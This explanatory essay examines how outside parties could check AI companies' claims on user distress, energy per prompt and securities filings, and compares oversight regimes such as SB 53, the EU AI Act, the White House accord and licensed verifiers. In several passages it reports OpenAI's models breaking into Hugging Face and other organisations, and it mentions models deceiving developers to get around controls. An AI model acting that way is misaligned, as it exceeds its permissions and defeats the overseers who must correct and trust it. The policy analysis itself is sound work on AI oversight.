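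To estimate how many users are in distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of psychosis, suicidal intent and unhealthy attachment with help from clinicians, then looked for those signs in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into both groups. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

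OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users show these signs in a given week dates from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as its methods and its users changed. Applying it to today's 1.2 billion users gives 1.8 million people, but the estimate may not hold for them. The yearly share also depends on whether the same people show these signs from week to week. It would be 0.15 percent if they were the same people every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8 percent, if they were different people every week.

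### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose that 0.15 percent of users really are at risk, and that a classifier finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 |
| Not flagged | 150 | about 997,500 | about 997,650 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

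About 43 percent of the flags are false, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99.9 percent of the people who are not at risk. A company that published the share of people it flagged would report 0.235 percent, which is more than 50 percent higher than the true figure.

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

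The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier with a 90 percent detection rate flags 0.15 percent of 800 million users:

| False-alarm rate | True share | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167% | 1.33 million |
| 0.05% | 0.111% | 0.89 million |
| 0.1% | 0.056% | 0.44 million |

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the result threefold. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in its post, OpenAI gives no error rates and does not explain whether the 0.15 percent is the share flagged or a corrected estimate. The figure could therefore be far too high or too low even if no one deliberately distorted it.

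The post also reports that a new model gave unsatisfactory responses 65 to 80 percent less often across the sensitive subjects. OpenAI both defined a satisfactory response and measured the improvement. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses, which also indicates an improvement, although the two comparisons use different older models. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of responses. Two people who each marked half the responses as bad at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so even expert judgment is a rather imprecise standard here.

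### What outside researchers could check

Researchers could learn a good deal from a random sample of conversations inside a secure system that let them take out only totals. The share of flags that are wrong would be easiest to measure. If clinicians judged 400 randomly chosen flags, the researchers could estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example above, the classifier misses 150 people among nearly a million it doesn't flag, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two of these cases. Researchers would do better to oversample conversations the classifier found borderline and weight the results to match the whole population. They could also mix in invented conversations, as a tester can plant break-ins to test an incident search.

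The clinicians should label conversations without knowing whether the classifier had flagged them, since a flag could sway their judgement. The company would still draw the sample, so researchers would need to confirm that nobody had first removed conversations that reflected badly on it. Researchers could partly check this by asking volunteers to export and donate their chat histories. Volunteers are not typical users, but a researcher could see whether their conversations appear in the company's records and are labelled sensibly.

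Even with full access to the conversations, researchers could not always tell which users were at risk. A novelist may write about suicide, and a person in danger may ask only for help with a spreadsheet. To find out how many flagged users were at risk, researchers would have to contact them or link their accounts to medical records, which would be hard to justify just to improve a statistic because it is so intrusive.

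### Google's figure for a median prompt

Meters measure electricity use directly, so it seems easier to verify. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. All twelve authors work at Google, and the data come from the company's own systems.

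The figure covers more than most earlier estimates do. The AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory that support them for 0.06. Machines kept on standby for surges add 0.02, and cooling and other data-centre overheads add another 0.02. The figure excludes model training, data storage, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's device. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours. To its credit, Google published the higher figure as its main result.

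Google's choice to report a median matters more. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt as the energy used by the "median prompt". Suppose 60 percent of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt, 30 percent to one that uses 1, and 10 percent to one that uses 10. The median is 0.2 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.42, about seven times as high. If the largest model used twice as much energy, the median would stay the same.

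Google defends its use of the median by saying that a few very demanding prompts distort the mean. The median is reasonable for estimating the footprint of an ordinary question, but anyone planning power stations needs the mean and the number of prompts, and the paper gives neither.

A median can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a provider runs two models that use 0.1 and 3 watt-hours per prompt. If the smaller model's share of prompts grows from 45 to 55 percent, the median falls by a factor of 30, while total consumption for the same number of prompts falls by only 17 percent. Google reports that its median fell by a factor of 33 in a year and attributes most of this to better models. Readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from a shift between models.

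The carbon figure also depends on the method of counting emissions from electricity. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, after crediting Google for the clean electricity it buys. With the average emissions of the grids that supply its data centres, which the paper also gives, the figure would be about 0.09 grams. Both methods follow accepted accounting standards.

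Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what this covered. The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a typical answer, based on a peer-reviewed assessment it carried out with a consulting firm and the national environment agency. That is 38 times Google's figure, but the two studies count different things, so Mistral's model doesn't necessarily emit 38 times as much. All these figures are also old, and if energy per prompt can change 33-fold in one year, a figure from mid-2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

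### Checking energy claims with meters

Utility records are good evidence of how much electricity a site uses, because the power company wrote them. Suppose a data centre that only answers prompts draws 100 megawatts around the clock, or 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, and handles a billion prompts a day. It must then use a mean of 2.4 watt-hours per prompt. If the operator advertises a median of 0.24, either a minority of prompts uses most of the electricity or something is wrong with the advertised figure.

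Data centres that run AI also run search, email and video, so a provider has to divide the electricity use among these services. Google divides it using internal records of which machine worked on which job, and an outsider with only the utility bill could not check the result. An auditor could attach separate meters to randomly chosen machines for a few days and compare the readings with Google's, as engineers did when they remeasured pollution in Gujarat. The auditor would also need the job records and the number of prompts, which only Google can supply.

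Researchers can measure the energy a downloadable model uses on their own hardware, but this doesn't reproduce a large commercial service, which handles many prompts at once and so uses less energy for each. Two existing methods also gave energy figures that differed by a factor of six for the same Llama model.

### When a figure enters a securities filing

A company selling shares to the American public must support its claims more firmly than one publishing a blog post. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which investors rely on in a first share sale, is dated 26 October. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion.

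An independent accounting firm must audit the annual accounts in such a filing. It checks samples of revenue against contracts and payment records, which other parties also hold. Quarterly results usually get a lighter review. The accounts in the first version of Anthropic's filing stopped at the end of June, and some critics accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that the company could not prepare the results to the required standard in 26 days. Anthropic added them a week later, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes slower growth and an operating loss. The company could not have left the quarter out, because the rules limit how old the accounts can be, and accounts that ended in June would have been too old for a sale in mid-November.

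The regulator does not vouch for these figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

The stronger deterrent is the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue if the registration statement was false about something important to investors, or misleading because it left out a fact. Buyers don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The law therefore covers some of the honest mistakes and omissions that ordinary fraud penalties miss, and with $81 billion of shares sold, the damages could be enormous.

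Both protections are weaker for operating figures. The auditor is responsible only for the accounts it certified, not for other numbers published with them. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) highlights two such numbers, the 40 percent saving and a count of 11,900 customers who spend more than $100,000. Those customers would account for at least $1.19 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year alone, so the count could be double the true number without conflicting with the audited total. Investors don't have the billing records that would settle it. The 40 percent claim is easier to test, because a customer can run the same tasks on both models and compare the bills, though the result will depend on the tasks.

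A lawsuit also needs a false statement. A user count that follows the company's own published definition may not be false, even if it greatly exceeds the number of people using the product. The regulator's 2020 guidance tells companies to define such measures and disclose changes in how they calculate them. Because the law protects investors, an error in the share of users in distress or the energy per prompt matters to a court only if it would have mattered to someone buying shares.

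Twitter overstated its daily users in its filings for three years before disclosing the error in April 2022. It had counted linked accounts as separate users, which inflated the total by up to 1.9 million, or less than 1 percent. Auditors approved the company's financial statements in each of those years.

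## Who must check the claims: California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and the White House accord

Securities law penalizes a false figure only when it misleads investors. California, New York and the European Union now have laws aimed at AI companies' safety claims, and in September 2026 six companies made voluntary promises at the White House. All four regimes get companies to write down how they manage risk, but they differ greatly in who checks what the companies write.

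| | What companies report, and to whom | Who checks | The checker's access | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks to the public, serious incidents to the state's emergency office | No required outside checker; the attorney general can sue | No set right to examine models | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks to the public, serious incidents to a state office | No required outside checker; the attorney general can sue | No set right to examine models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
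| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and serious incidents to the European Commission | The Commission, plus evaluators the company chooses | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Findings to a committee of the company's own board | An auditor the company hires | Left open in the published deadlines | None |

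### California's first year

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

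Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The California Legislature exempted these reports, the internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a company told the state with what it told the public. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names.

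The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. "Misleading" could cover a true statement that omits something important, which a ban on false numbers would not cover. But the act exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so it will rarely apply to biased claims that everyone involved sincerely believes.

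Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company has a 10 percent chance of paying the full amount, the fine deters only violations that would gain it less than $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer. Fear of bad publicity and stricter laws probably deters violations more.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify what they say. A year after the act passed, companies are already publishing, but much of the system for verifying their disclosures has yet to be built. The report lists unsettled questions about which companies such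 policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The clearest gap so far concerns the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which California decided did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Under these rules, California could record no critical incidents in a year when models broke into several real organisations.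 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

SB 53 protects few of the employees who could tell the state about incidents that fall outside the boundary. Its whistleblower rules cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A programmer on another team who notices that a report leaves out a bad test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, and leaving out a test result may not be illegal.

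On 18 November 2026 California published proposals that would close several of these gaps. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards written by the state instead of the companies, compulsory independent testing from training through to use, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Companies do not have to follow these recommendations unless they become law.

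### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same design as SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California allows 15 days, but in both states the deadline runs only from when the company knows about the incident. Neither deadline would therefore have led to earlier reporting of the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months.

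The act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but can comply no matter how rigorous they are and need not give their findings to the state. A developer also breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so it can minimize its legal risk by promising little there.

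Schwab wants compulsory assessments to cover whether the company follows its framework, whether its tests of the model's abilities can be repeated, whether its safeguards hold up under attack, and whether the framework is adequate. She considers the last arguably the most important, and also the hardest to assess because no authoritative standard exists. A verifier who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a bad framework, much as verifiers of forest credits approved the results of bad methods.

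The case for starting with disclosure anyway is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument about the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. This is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to do without a checker, since a law can require an audit and allow the methods to be updated.

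### The EU's powers to inspect

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

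Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An incident can qualify even if nobody was injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to count under the EU rules than under California's.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators, whom the company chooses. A company doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

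The Commission can then check the company's claims itself. It can request documents, appoint its own experts and demand access to the model, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.8 billion. Even a 10 percent chance of paying it would deter violations worth up to €180 million to the company.

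The Commission needs a reason to inspect a model, whereas Gujarat's backchecks were random. It can evaluate a model when a company's documents leave doubt about whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A company whose documents raise no doubts may never be inspected.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

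The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

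Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The pledges also remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding.

The White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope that excludes the main risks, and receive a favourable report. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a business that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the omission still matters.

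### Letting the company choose its checker

The accord, the two state laws and the EU code all let a company choose its own outside evaluator, if it uses one. This has practical advantages. Few people can test a leading model properly, a company will more readily share its secrets with someone it trusts, and it can begin testing without waiting for a government to set up an agency.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has taken roughly this view. It treats outside assessments as a way to confirm, test or supplement a developer's own work where appropriate, which leaves the developer in charge of the process. Some members have since gone further. In June 2026 Anthropic said in a policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough", and by September OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress that would require outside evaluators.

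In Gujarat, false reports fell sharply under a scheme that stopped factories from choosing their auditors. This evidence counts seriously against letting companies choose their own. A company can get a false report without asking for one if it is free to hire a different auditor the next year.

METR's independent funding avoids part of this problem, but personal ties remain a difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended, which addresses the charge of a direct conflict but not the wider complaint from some White House officials and AI executives that evaluators and companies are too close. The pool of experts is small, and companies and evaluators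 reply that former lab employees are well suited to the work. People also move between the two sides in policy. Contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

Evaluators chosen by a company can still publish findings it doesn't welcome, as METR has. But a clean report from such an evaluator is much harder to rely on, particularly if the public never hears about evaluators the company turned down.

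### Licensed verification organisations

Under a second model, a government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to verify that companies meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit and the model's main advocate, calls these independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves. Licensed specialists could keep improving their tests while public officials decided what counts as safe enough. Fathom also wants IVOs to examine AI models with their own tools instead of just auditing paperwork.

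Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Virginia is studying the model. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June 2026, included a section on independent verification. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

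California signed its version, SB 813, into law on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An IVO that redacts its annual report to the state must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. A completed audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not settle the case.

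A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A bill summary published by CalMatters adds that auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

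AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that most of these schemes are weak because developers would typically still select and pay the organisation that certifies them. California's ban on payment by results does not remove the pressure to approve a company, since an IVO that fails it can still lose the next contract. The risk of losing their licences did not keep Gujarat's auditors accurate either.

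A licensing scheme could correct this if the agency assigned the verifier, paid it from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of its tests. Anthropic's June framework adopts part of this approach, with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risks. California's agency has more than a year to write its rules, and SB 813 does not appear to stop it from considering how IVOs are chosen.

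### An industry body

The companies could also set up a checker together. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

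Such a body could draw on the companies' own experts and revise its tests quickly. If every member paid a fixed levy, no company could punish an examiner by withholding a fee. The central fund in Gujarat provided the same protection, but the factories did not run that fund. AI companies compete, but they all benefit if the public and lawmakers believe that AI is safe, so a body they control could be lenient with every member. FINRA answers to a government regulator partly for this reason. A voluntary AI body without such a regulator would also have little power over members that ignored it.

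Elon Musk has suggested that rival labs, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. A rival would have a motive to find faults rather than overlook them, but also to exaggerate them and to learn how the model works. Some observers doubt that such fierce competitors would agree to this. No study has compared rivals with hired auditors as testers.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These would include measurement standards, ways to report failed tests to outsiders and an obligation to fix faults. Her point applies to every kind of checker, but especially to an industry body, because its members would have to impose those obligations on themselves.

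### A public agency

A government agency does not need the company's business or goodwill, and a law can give it a right to enter. The proposals differ on what the agency should do with a bad result. According to Fathom's comparison, Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role, and the June draft in Congress would have sent a dispute over the result to court.

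The usual objection is that officials know less than the companies and move more slowly. A White House official told Curi bluntly of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." But Britain's AI Security Institute found its own July incident quickly, which is some evidence against the objection.

The experience of older regulators suggests that independence from the company is necessary but not enough. Regulators' laboratories were independent of Volkswagen but missed its cheating, and doubling the regulator's own inspections in Gujarat apparently did little to cut pollution. An AI agency would also need varied tests and the power to act on the results.

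An agency that checks these claims would also need independence from its own government. The current US administration favours letting the industry police itself, and Rubio-Licht reports that the administration does not believe AI presents the kind of risks the companies warn about. A government with these views could tell the agency not to use its access, however good that access was. A fixed budget, published methods and a duty to publish results would make such interference harder.

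### An insurer with its own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still pay the insurer, as it would a hired auditor, but an insurer that underestimated a model's risks would have to pay the resulting claims. That would give insurers a more direct reason to be accurate than any of the other four checkers has.

The incentive works best for harms that are common enough to price. Car insurers have decades of claims to learn from, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI accidents. An insurer also cares only about the losses it has to cover.

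Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion, and the law requires $10 billion of cover. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It will set its premium and its inspection budget as if the expected harm were a fiftieth of its true size. Raising the required cover does not help with disasters large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

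Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no money at stake and no reason to check a provider's claims about it. Compulsory insurance could therefore be a good check on claims about ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, but a poor one on claims about catastrophe.

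The evidence on auditor independence supports taking the choice of checker away from the company more strongly than it supports using any one kind of organisation. Gujarat's auditors were still private firms after the reform. A licensed verifier or an industry body could do honest work if someone else assigned it, paid it and remeasured some of its results. None of the four current regimes meets all three conditions. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can send in its own experts.

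### Four levels of assurance

Whoever chooses the auditor, readers of its report need to know how thoroughly it looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The levels rise as the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What a clean report supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | About the best that evaluators get today, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The system passed, if the company's information was accurate |
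| AAL-2 | More of the risks across the whole company | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The company's main claims hold, unless it hid something carefully |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deep access, with few assumptions left unchecked | High confidence in the company's claims |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to expose deliberate concealment | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters |

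The report recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and pilot projects to change that.

The levels cover companies as well as models because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, and because testing one component reveals little about who can steal the weights or overrule the safety team. Depending on the level, auditors might inspect the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

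METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on what the company had written. METR's eleven-week study looks closer to AAL-2, but it covered the pace of research rather than the company's overall risks. Neither could have ruled out careful deception. At AAL-4, an auditor would need proof that it had been given the right model and complete records, and secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could provide only part of that.

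An audit at a higher level can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, after an update to the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Periodic deep audits would cover things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and automated monitoring would check for changes in the service itself.

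The report also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and can bar them from that work. An AI equivalent could revoke an auditor's accreditation and recheck a random sample of audits. Many of the report's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain business from more auditing, so their support for oversight of auditors is more persuasive than their support for audits.

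The White House accord doesn't require any particular assurance level. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor for either a broad investigation at AAL-2 or a short review of documents the company selected itself.
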